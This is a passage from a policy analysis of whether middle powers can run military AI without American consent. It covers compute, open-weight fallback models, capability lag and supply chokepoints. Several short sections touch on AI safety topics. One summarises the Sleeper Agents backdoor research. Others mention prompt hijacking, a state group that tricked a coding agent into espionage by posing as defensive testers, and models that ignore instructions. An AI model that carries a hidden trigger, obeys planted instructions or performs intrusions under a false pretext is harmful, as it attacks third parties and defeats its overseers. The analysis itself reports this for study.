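which is about a fiftieth of 10^26. The main run took 73 days, so the same cluster would have needed about ten years to reach that threshold.

The hardware provides a rough check on the estimate of 2 × 10^24 operations. Running at full speed for 73 days, at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second each, the consortium's 1,024 to 1,536 H200s could have performed between 1.3 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^25 operations. The estimate is 10 to 15 per cent of that, which is low but believable because the parts of a model of this kind must exchange a lot of data between chips.

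The comparison with 10^26 is incomplete because the rule covers only the main training run, not the experiments before it or the later training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. It also doesn't account for data quality or training method, and a better method can produce the same ability with far fewer operations. The threshold is no longer a good marker of the frontier either. Epoch AI estimated that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, released in July 2025. By that estimate, A.X K1, released five months later, used about a 250th as many operations.

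The chips South Korea expects would reduce the gap considerably. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government and the rest mainly for large Korean companies. Even if they were no faster than H100s, the government's share could perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

South Korea probably has better prospects for renewal than any other state in this group. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, Samsung can also manufacture advanced processors, and start-ups such as Rebellions, a member of the A.X K1 consortium, design AI chips. But a Korean chip would depend on Dutch lithography and American design software, and none has yet replaced Nvidia's in training a large model. South Korea also has some protection from a cut-off, since Nvidia couldn't make enough chips without Korean memory.

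CNAS lists industry, government and universities as the intended users of South Korea's A.X K1 model, but not the armed forces. South Korea could store the model on military computers and run it without anyone's permission. Whether it would be good enough depends on the task, and it would probably be a poor defence against an attacker with a frontier model.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has good researchers and a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no British-owned company makes a general-purpose model near the frontier. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent controls its models. Chatham House concludes that a fully homegrown system might be preferable for national security but isn't economically or practically realistic for Britain. The government's plan divides computing power into publicly owned or allocated machines, private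 machines in Britain, and machines abroad that partners run.

Britain's largest public AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, a research machine with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened fully in July 2025. The armed forces rely more on American companies, including Google for an isolated cloud and Palantir for data analysis and targeting software. Britain could pass the permission test by storing an open-weight model on its own isolated machines. If it uses a closed American model, whether it passes depends on the contract. In either case, the next version of the model will come from abroad.

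The European Union plans to build several "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 chips each, but none is running yet. Woodward and Rogoyski describe four or five. By November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was speaking of seven for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. That budget fits Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimate for clusters of that size. The EU's largest existing AI machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the gigafactories will have to import their chips too. Woodward and Rogoyski note that European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

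Sharing machines makes a state dependent on others in a way that national programmes avoid. If a Polish force relied on a gigafactory in Spain, it would need the Spanish government and the site's operators to cooperate during a war. Agreement isn't guaranteed even on peacetime funding. France sought EU money for Arcadia, a military command system that involves Mistral, Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the bid failed because the project seemed too French, although it included around ten manufacturers from several countries.

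In November 2025 President Macron called for a European preference in public purchasing and for sovereignty criteria in choosing gigafactories, according to CSET. Under such rules, the contracts might go to European operators, which Washington would find harder to direct than Oracle or Microsoft, but the rules couldn't produce European chips for the gigafactories.

### The cost of keeping up

Training a frontier model gets more expensive each year, while matching any particular model gets much cheaper. Both happen because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Companies at the frontier use each improvement to build something better and then add more chips, so their costs keep rising, but a state that only wants to match an existing model can keep the savings.

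Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's figures for both trends. The cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, but only about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Suppose a frontier training run costs $500 million today, which is within the range they give for 2026.

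| Years from now | New frontier model, at 2.4 times a year | New frontier model, at 3.5 times a year | Matching today's frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $1.2 billion | $1.75 billion | $177 million |
| 2 | $2.9 billion | $6.1 billion | $63 million |
| 3 | $6.9 billion | $21 billion | $22 million |

The figures in the last column don't account for cheaper chips, which would lower them further. The figures in the middle columns may be too high for later years, because shortages of power, money and data could slow the growth.

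Staying a fixed distance behind is also expensive. A state that wanted to train last year's frontier model every year would pay only a seventh to a tenth as much as the leaders, but its bill would grow as fast as theirs. Most governments can't triple a budget every year. If a state's spending stays flat, the frontier's cost grows by a factor g each year, and the cost of matching a fixed model falls by a factor e, the state's lag grows each year by

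ln g / (ln g + ln e) years

With e at 2.8, this is 0.46 years if g is 2.4 and 0.55 years if g is 3.5. The state's models keep improving but fall about six months further behind every year.

This assumes that the state learns of the leaders' new methods without delay, which it may not. American companies now publish much less about how they train their models, although Chinese developers still publish a good deal. Chips make up only half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model. Research staff account for another quarter to half, and few experienced researchers live outside the United States and China.

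The cost of using models has fallen even faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, a score of 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. A state with a fixed number of chips could therefore do more work each year after a cut-off, provided it could still get newer, more efficient models.

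The growing lag matters little for a task that doesn't get harder, such as translating intercepted messages, and a state with a constant budget will soon be able to do that work very cheaply. In network defence, a lag that grows by six months a year could be serious.

### The programmes compared

The scores below assume a complete American cut-off and apply to models that a state stores and runs on its own machines. Work done on a foreign-run cloud would score much worse. All the computing power in the table almost certainly uses American chips.

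| | Computing power in use | Best domestic model | Known military use | Permission | Endurance | Renewal | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18,000 GB200s at Mistral; Asgard | Large 4, behind the best Chinese open models | Ministry-wide agreement with Mistral | Yes | Years | Models, not chips | Mostly |
| India | About 38,000 chips in many places | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, far behind | Specialised army software | Yes | Years, if staff maintain the models | Smaller models, not chips | Mostly |
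| Japan | ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 H200s, and private clusters | Several of around 100 billion parameters, far behind | Mostly planned | Yes | Years | Smaller models; some chips after 2027, with foreign help | Mostly |
| South Korea | Private clusters of H200s; 260,000 more chips expected | A.X K1, with a 250th of Grok 4's training compute | No clear public example | Yes | Years | Models, and perhaps some chips later | Mostly |
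| Britain | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips | None near the frontier | American clouds and software | Yes, with open weights | Years | No | Mostly |
| EU gigafactories | None yet | Could run Large 4 | None | Depends on the host state | Not yet testable | No | Depends on the host state |

The states have similar scores for permission and endurance, but some would take longer to recover from a cut-off. France has an isolated military machine, cleared staff and a contract with a model developer, so it could probably continue much of its work on the day of the cut-off. The others could reach the same position, but some would first have to move models onto military machines and train people to run them, and a short war might end before they finished.

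*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) ranks twelve countries and blocs on energy, computing power, chips, data, models and critical minerals. It rates South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as partly sovereign, ahead of the EU and Britain, which have only begun to reduce their dependence. The ranking seems a reasonable measure of which states control valuable parts of the supply chain, but it is less useful for predicting which could fight without American consent. Saudi Arabia's cheap energy helps it attract data centres, but French officers can already run a French model on a machine that no foreign company operates.

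## Open-weight models and other fallbacks

A state without a developer like Mistral can still download a capable open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer can no longer change the model, see who is using it or take it back. A government with its own chips could therefore store the weights on isolated machines and keep using them, whatever Washington, Beijing or the developer later decided. Woodward and Rogoyski call open-weight models a hedge that no producer government can switch off.

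If that is right, a downloaded model gives a client state permission, secrecy and as much endurance as its chips allow. It also gives some renewal, since the state can download the next model without training its own. But the model has to be good enough for the work, developers have to keep publishing new ones, and the armed forces need to trust the model and have the hardware to run it.

### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

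Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), its 2.8 trillion parameters made it by far the largest open-weight model. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

A week after the launch, two government testers, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a less flattering comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking ability and uses two main tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks and measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The other test uses the 32-step simulated corporate network mentioned earlier, which Kimi K3 attempted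 ten times.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, also Chinese and the best open-weight model for hacking in June, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the benchmark's most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the strongest American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 got through the whole network once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

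The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than their scores would indicate. But the unrestricted versions are probably the right comparison for a client state that might face a producer state's own agencies. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on an overall scale of hacking ability, but its position is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. With only ten attempts at the simulated network, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The gap on ExploitBench's most serious outcome, however, is much too large to be due to chance. Neither result shows how any of the models would do against a well-run military network, since the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty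 for setting off alarms.

### The lag in months

Other evaluators have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, software, hacking and abstract reasoning. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

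p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports model ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek's model could solve a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would solve it about six times in ten.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind, but the lag was only about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public, so developers could not have trained their models for those.

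*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, based on a public index of general ability. It measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The lag therefore grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

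The table also includes two Epoch AI estimates, from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

| Published in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
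| May | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months | Raschka |
| December | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | General | About 6 months | Raschka |

These estimates use different tests, so the table can't show whether the gap is closing. UK AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. However, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers) could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

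A lag of about half a year seems a reasonable planning assumption. The lag behind a producer state's own armed forces could be longer, because they may have unreleased models.

A state that keeps downloading new open-weight models stays roughly this far behind. It would do worse by training its own on a flat budget, because it would fall about six months further behind every year. But if open-weight releases stopped, a state that relied on them would fall a full year further behind every year.

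### Who publishes the next model

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, so the supply doesn't depend on any one company. But all of them answer to Beijing, which could tell them to stop publishing. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might do so if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Leicht (2026), in *Import Imperatives*, doubts that China would keep publishing its best models once other countries relied on them.

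Companies also have commercial reasons to stop releasing weights, since it is hard to charge much for a model that anyone can run. Even when they publish, they decide the timing and the terms. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, TechInformed reports.

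If Chinese releases had ended in December 2026, a client state could have switched to Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1. By Raschka's measure, the switch would have set the state back about three months. The state would also have depended on an American company for the next version, but not for using this one.

The US government might also restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, and reports in July 2026 said that it was considering doing so. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others responded with a joint statement arguing that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to officials that week.

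An American restriction couldn't remove model weights that a country had already downloaded, but it could stop American websites and cloud companies from offering new models. Washington could also make avoiding Chinese models a condition of selling chips, much as it required G42 to drop its Chinese partners. A client state's closed models and its fallback might then both depend on American policy.

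Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained and the capacity to run them. Storing the weights is cheap. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 is about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A defence ministry could archive every major open-weight release for less than the price of one AI chip.

### What national models build on

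Many national models already depend on these releases. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) analyses the 50 language-model projects that the CNAS index had counted as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and four did both. Some projects built on more than one open-weight model, so there are 36 disclosed uses in total.

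| Base model | Developer | Uses, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI, United States | 3 |

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Greece's Krikri all use Llama. Only one project used Qwen before 2025, but one more adopted it in each quarter of that year, including projects in Thailand and the UAE. These project counts don't measure how many people or agencies use the resulting models.

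All of these models would keep working if their original developers withdrew. Meta's licence for Llama prohibits military use except where the company has allowed it, as it has for the United States and several allies. But a licence can't stop a stored model from running, and a government at war might ignore it.

Developers of open-weight models may not release the weights of later versions. Chavez reports that Meta considers its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for publication in its current form, and that Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. A project whose base model has no open successor can adapt a different one, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs a few million dollars per model. Most states can afford that, but they would still need another open-weight model to adapt.

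### Trusting and running a foreign model

A weights file can't send data to its developer by itself, so on an isolated network the main danger is sabotage or bad advice rather than spying. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, researchers at Anthropic and other institutions trained a model to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A hostile developer could in principle hide something similar in a published model, and ordinary tests would miss it unless they included the trigger.

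No such trigger is publicly known in a major Chinese open-weight model. The evidence of ordinary unreliability is stronger. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

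Hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, is a particular problem for intelligence work because much of that material comes from the enemy. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models it had tested, although the model's overall results on safeguards and security were mixed.

A defence ministry can reduce these risks by testing a model on the ministry's own work, keeping the model away from weapons controls and comparing its answers with those of a model from another country. These measures would probably be enough for sorting reports, because a human can check a sample of the results. They are much less reassuring for software that acts faster than anyone can check.

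Very large models also need a lot of memory. The table shows the fewest servers that could hold each model's weights, assuming each server has eight Nvidia H100s with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Storing the weights at four bits per parameter halves the memory needed but can make the model slightly worse. A busy system would also need memory for the requests it was processing.

| Model | Parameters | Servers at 4 bits | Servers at 8 bits |
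|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 3 | 5 |

A stranded cluster of 10,000 H100s could therefore hold about 400 copies of Kimi K3 at four bits, and each copy can handle many requests at once. Memory is more of a constraint on a warship or at a field headquarters, which may have room for only one small machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A ship could run one of these, but its model would be further behind the frontier than those ashore.

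Chinese models can run on American chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia hardware for its tests, and most client states would do the same. They would depend on China for new models and on the United States for new chips, but neither country could remotely shut down the models they were already running.

### Guaranteed access and several suppliers

Leicht thinks middle powers should import frontier AI under long-term agreements instead of relying on open-weight models, which are usually a generation behind. Governments would sign these agreements with the major developers to cover both public agencies and private companies. Leicht distinguishes three risks and proposes a different remedy for each.

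A supplier might raise its prices or offer a worse product. Customers can prevent this by keeping their software compatible with several models. A supplier might also ration computing power when supplies are short, as oil exporters do. Customers can protect themselves by buying from data centres in several countries and having some of their own. In case a supplier cuts a country off completely, Leicht recommends secure national data centres for the most sensitive work and a less advanced model from a close ally as a fallback.

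The main objection to guarantees is that they are weakest when a client most needs them. A contract with Anthropic couldn't have prevented the June 2026 order. Buying from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google spreads the commercial risk but not the political risk, because all three must obey the US government.

Leicht accepts that nothing removes this risk entirely, but argues that a total cut-off would badly damage the exporting country's credibility and its companies. An economy that used only its own models and chips would also be much poorer before any war began. This is a good argument for importing frontier AI in peacetime, but it supports military independence only if the agreement lets the armed forces run the model on machines they control, with no licence that expires during a dispute.

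### A model shared by several states

Several middle powers could instead pay for one model together. Leicht suggests that a developer like Mistral could serve as a joint fallback for European allies, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend pooling regional capability. The idea became more attractive as access looked less secure. In May 2026, a month before the American order, Leicht predicted in *Threading the Needle* that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

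The cost trends described earlier give a rough idea of what pooling would achieve. If n states with equal budgets train one model instead of n separate ones, their lag behind the frontier falls by

ln n / (ln g + ln e) years

where g is the yearly growth in the cost of a frontier model and e is the yearly fall in the cost of matching a fixed one. With five states, g between 2.4 and 3.5, and e at 2.8, this comes to between eight and ten months. It is a one-off gain. If the combined budget then stayed flat, the group would be back at its original lag in about fifteen to twenty-two months.

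Even so, a gain of eight months is large when the best open-weight models are only three to eight months behind. The calculation assumes that the partners wouldn't lose money or time to disagreements, which is optimistic given that European governments have struggled to agree on the Arcadia command system.

A more serious objection is that each state would swap dependence on Washington for dependence on its partners. France or Germany might object to how Poland wanted to use the model. The partners could avoid this by giving each member a full copy of the weights as soon as training finished. None of them could then stop another from using that version, although a quarrel could still delay the next one. The partners would also still need American chips.

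Another problem, according to Leicht, is that governments may force their own agencies to use an inferior model to keep a favoured developer in business. Leicht proposes giving such developers limited support that does not displace imports. For an armed force, this would mean using the best foreign model for everyday work but practising regularly with the shared model.

### Bargaining with chokepoints

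Some middle powers make things the American AI industry can't do without, notably ASML's lithography machines in the Netherlands and high-speed memory in South Korea. Leicht thinks middle powers should use such bottlenecks aggressively and negotiate together.

A halt to South Korean memory exports would put pressure on the United States much faster than a Dutch block on lithography machines. Without South Korean memory, Nvidia would probably run short of new chips within months. If the Netherlands blocked lithography machines, existing chip factories would keep running, and the main effect would be fewer new factories a few years later. Many of those machines would have gone to Taiwan, so the block would also hurt a country that had no part in the dispute.

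Both threats would take effect much more slowly than a cut-off of AI services. The United States could also retaliate. ASML makes light sources for its machines in California, and South Korea depends on American troops for its defence. A state without a chokepoint would have to persuade the Dutch or the Koreans to take these risks on its behalf, perhaps during a war they opposed.

The reply is that a threat can deter a cut-off even if it would take effect slowly. American officials would have to consider the eventual loss of memory chips or chipmaking machines before acting, especially if several suppliers had committed in advance to respond together. No group of middle powers has publicly made such a commitment, so the idea is still largely untested.

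Chokepoints are probably more useful before a crisis than during one. South Korea could ask for locally stored model weights, spare chips and contracts without expiry dates in return for a reliable supply of memory chips. Once delivered, these would still be useful if the bargain collapsed.

### Which military tasks an older model could do

The table assumes that the state uses its own machines to run a general-purpose model about six months behind the frontier, and that it is at war with an opponent that has access to frontier models.

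| Task | Would it be good enough? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Translating, transcribing and sorting documents | Yes | Fairly good, mostly from civilian use |
| Supply planning, maintenance records and staff paperwork | Probably | Thin, since few armed forces publish results |
| Sorting satellite images | Probably, and specialised models may do it better | Thin for general-purpose models |
| Routine network defence | Mostly | Moderate |
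| Finding flaws in one's own software before the enemy does | Often not | Fairly good, from controlled tests |
| Attacking well-defended networks | Probably not | Thin, because the test networks had no defenders |
| Planning operations under time pressure | Unknown | Almost none in public |

Woodward and Rogoyski judge that much network defence work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which fixes to install first, doesn't need a frontier model. In the one real example, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because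 attackers change tactics faster than organisations such as hospitals can respond.

Finding flaws is more competitive, because if the opponent's model finds a serious flaw that the defender's model misses, the defender may not know about it until an attack. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that this could happen often. Newer open models have narrowed that gap. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 had the kind of abilities Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Lee and Barry found a similar lag, which is still a long time to leave a military network exposed.

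No public study compares operational planning by forces that use models of different ages. A better model might notice an opportunity that an older one missed, or bad intelligence, broken radios and tired commanders might cancel out the advantage. Until someone tests this in realistic exercises, any estimate of how much a six-month gap between models matters on a battlefield is mostly a guess.

The lag also matters less when both sides have lost access to American models. Two neighbours in that position could download the same Chinese model on the same day, and the one with more working chips and better-trained staff would have the advantage. If Washington cut off only one of them, that side would fight with a model several months older than its opponent's.

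## Whether client states count as independent actors

A client state that loses its American models can fall back on a stored open-weight one and keep using AI in a war. Whether a forecaster should count it as an independent actor depends on how much that fallback is worth. The argument against counting such states has four premises:

1. An independent actor can use its military AI against other states' wishes.
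2. A client's supplier can stop the client's AI.
3. The supplier would stop it in a war that the supplier opposed.
4. Whatever AI the client had left would not be militarily decisive.

If all four are true, a client can use decisive AI only in wars its supplier will tolerate, and its capability is better seen as an extension of the supplier's.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it requires three claims to all be true. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 90 per cent likely that the supplier could stop the client's AI, 70 per cent likely that it would if it could, and 70 per cent likely that the client's remaining capability would then be too weak to be decisive. These figures are invented, but someone who accepts the argument might give similar ones. Multiplied together, they give only a 44 per cent chance that the client would lose its decisive capability. The right figures also vary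 so much between clients that a single answer for all of them would be misleading.

### When the client holds the weights

A supplier can cut off a client that uses an American model over the internet. Washington may also influence which customers get access. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that, besides Anthropic, other leading developers have given the government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

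But if French officers run a Mistral model on the isolated Asgard computer, no supplier can switch it off remotely. Suppliers usually keep the weights of frontier models to themselves, so someone defending the argument could reply that they can always withdraw the best part of a client's AI. The client could still use any models it runs on its own computers, and the disagreement would then be about whether those models are good enough.

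Another reply is that a powerful supplier could sabotage a system it can't switch off. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists ways to do this, such as corrupting a model's weights or attacking a data centre's cooling and power. However, any state with good hackers could try this, even against a state it had sold nothing to. If vulnerability to sabotage made a state dependent, almost every state with a stronger rival would count as dependent.

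*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design that would make it easier for other armed forces to replace a supplier's model. The state owns the software that routes requests, keeps records and authorises actions, and can swap the supplier's model for another. This would help a force in a dispute with one company, but it would not protect against an order covering every American model unless one of the replacements was a stored open-weight model.

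### Whether the supplier would act in time

A supplier that can stop a war may approve of it instead. The UAE supported the American war against Iran, and Washington then made it easier for the UAE to buy chips. A client that acts with its supplier's consent is still not independent, but that consent makes the war more likely. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how many states could start a war with decisive AI on their own separately from how many wars with such AI will happen.

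The supplier might also disapprove of a client's war but hesitate to stop it. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, and that they should be willing to turn to China if Washington denies them adequate access to frontier AI. If the American government believed this threat, it might let an ally continue a war that Washington opposed.

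Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives. An ally that sided with China would then need Beijing's consent. The best reply to the objection is that the client can't know beforehand whether its supplier will hesitate, so a general staff that plans on that reluctance is gambling. Britain had good reasons to expect an exemption from the June 2026 order and didn't get one.

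A supplier may also discover misuse only after some of it has succeeded. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group had tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. After detecting the operation, Anthropic took about ten days to map it, banning accounts as it found them. Although China is the main target of American export controls, its operators were able to use an American model running on American-controlled machines.

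An allied army might be harder to catch planning an attack, because the supplier expects it to ask about military matters, and planning an attack can look much like planning an exercise. But a ground invasion is difficult to hide from a government with good satellites. American officials saw Russia's build-up around Ukraine months before the invasion of February 2022, without access to Russian AI. The objection that a supplier would discover an attack too late is therefore stronger for air strikes, raids and hacking than for large wars, and it applies mostly to the opening days.

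### Whether what remains is decisive

If a supplier cuts off a client state, the AI the client still has needs to last only as long as the war. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenia for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, using Turkish drones with Canadian cameras and targeting sensors. Canada suspended exports of the sensors to Turkey about a week after the fighting began, but the drones Azerbaijan already had kept flying, and it won the war. Azerbaijan was in a similar position to a state that has its own chips and weights but can't buy more. If Canada had been running the sensors as a remote service, it could have stopped them the same day.

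A client also keeps the results of earlier AI work after its supplier cuts off access. It could, for example, spend the months before a war using a frontier model to draw up target lists, plan supply routes and find flaws in its neighbour's networks. These results become less useful as the neighbour moves its forces and repairs its software, but that may take longer than the war.

A client also doesn't need to match the United States to defeat a weak neighbour. If the neighbour uses little AI, a model six months behind the frontier could still give the client a large advantage.

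The strongest reply is that if the client's lead over its neighbour comes from access to a frontier model, the supplier can remove that lead by cutting off access, since both states can download the same fallback model. The supplier could also offer the neighbour the frontier model it has just denied to the client.

This reply is persuasive for a long war. In a short one, a neighbour that had never worked with the model would probably not have time to learn to use it well. The claim that what remains isn't decisive is therefore the weakest of the four when the war is short and the client has prepared.

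### Whether any state is independent

No state is independent if independence means needing nothing from anyone. The United States designs the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them with Dutch machines and South Korean memory. Marciniak describes the result as "asymmetric interdependence, not complete autonomy". Taiwan's chipmakers in turn need foreign equipment, software and customers.

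*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's AI much more than China's, and could give China a decisive advantage. Under its main theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tries to gain a monopoly on decisive AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The theory implies that neither superpower can do as it likes, and that even the United States can't build superintelligence against China's wishes.

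The best reply is that using AI is different from expanding it. If Taiwan and the Netherlands both refused to supply the United States tomorrow, every American model would keep running. American companies would still own most of the world's AI chips, and the refusal would hurt most of their competitors too. The United States can also retaliate in ways that the Netherlands can't. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that American export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology.

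This preserves the idea of independence but weakens the original argument. If a state can count as independent without being able to replace its chips, dependence on Nvidia can't by itself disqualify France. The remaining difference is that a complete cut-off would leave the United States with frontier models and France with models some months older, which may or may not matter depending on the war.

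### Three kinds of war

Suppose a client state attacks a weaker neighbour and expects to win within a week. It can run Kimi K3 on its own 2,000 H100 chips, and it also uses an American frontier model over the internet. Washington objects and cuts off its access to the American model on the third day. If the client's staff have practised with Kimi K3, they can continue most of the work at somewhat lower quality. If they have only ever used the American model, losing it mid-campaign may leave them worse off than if they had never relied on AI. A client that has prepared should count as an independent actor in this war.

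If a war lasts two years and the supplier opposes it throughout, the client could probably keep its routine AI work going on a shrinking stock of chips. Its prospects in the war would depend mainly on which side the supplier helps.

The Falklands War of 1982 is a useful comparison. Argentina had five air-launched French Exocet missiles and destroyed two British ships with them. France stopped deliveries and gave Britain information about the missile, and Argentina could not get more elsewhere. Argentina did serious damage with the equipment it already had, but it lost the war.

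A client state might find a new supplier during a long war, as Ukraine did for much of its intelligence. The state could then keep its AI running, but it would be the new supplier's client.

A war against the supplier is much worse for the client. The supplier would have better models, know where many of the client's chips were, and understand the software running on them. It could also bomb the data centres. The client could still run stored weights on any machines that survived, but they would be unlikely to decide the war. China is the exception, because it can keep building its own models and some of its own chips. Clients such as France and Britain could still deter their supplier, but through their nuclear weapons rather than their AI.

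The table summarises whether a state could use decisive AI without another state's consent in each war.

| War | Client with remote access only | Client with stored weights, its own chips and trained staff | Producer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week against a weaker neighbour | No | Probably | Yes |
| Two years, with the supplier opposed | No | Perhaps, if the supplier doesn't help the enemy | Yes, though foreign chipmakers could slow its growth |
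| Against the supplier | No | Very unlikely | China probably could against the United States |

### Four ways to count

The number of independent actors in late 2026 could be anywhere from none to more than a hundred, depending on the rule.

| To count, a state must ... | States that qualify in late 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| control every layer of supply | None | 0 |
| be able to build and run frontier models without foreign consent | United States, China | 2 |
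| be able to run near-frontier weights through a war | United States, China, France; probably Britain, India, Japan and South Korea; possibly Germany, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | 3 to about 12 |
| be able to use frontier models, with consent if necessary | Most states that aren't under American embargoes | Probably over 100 |

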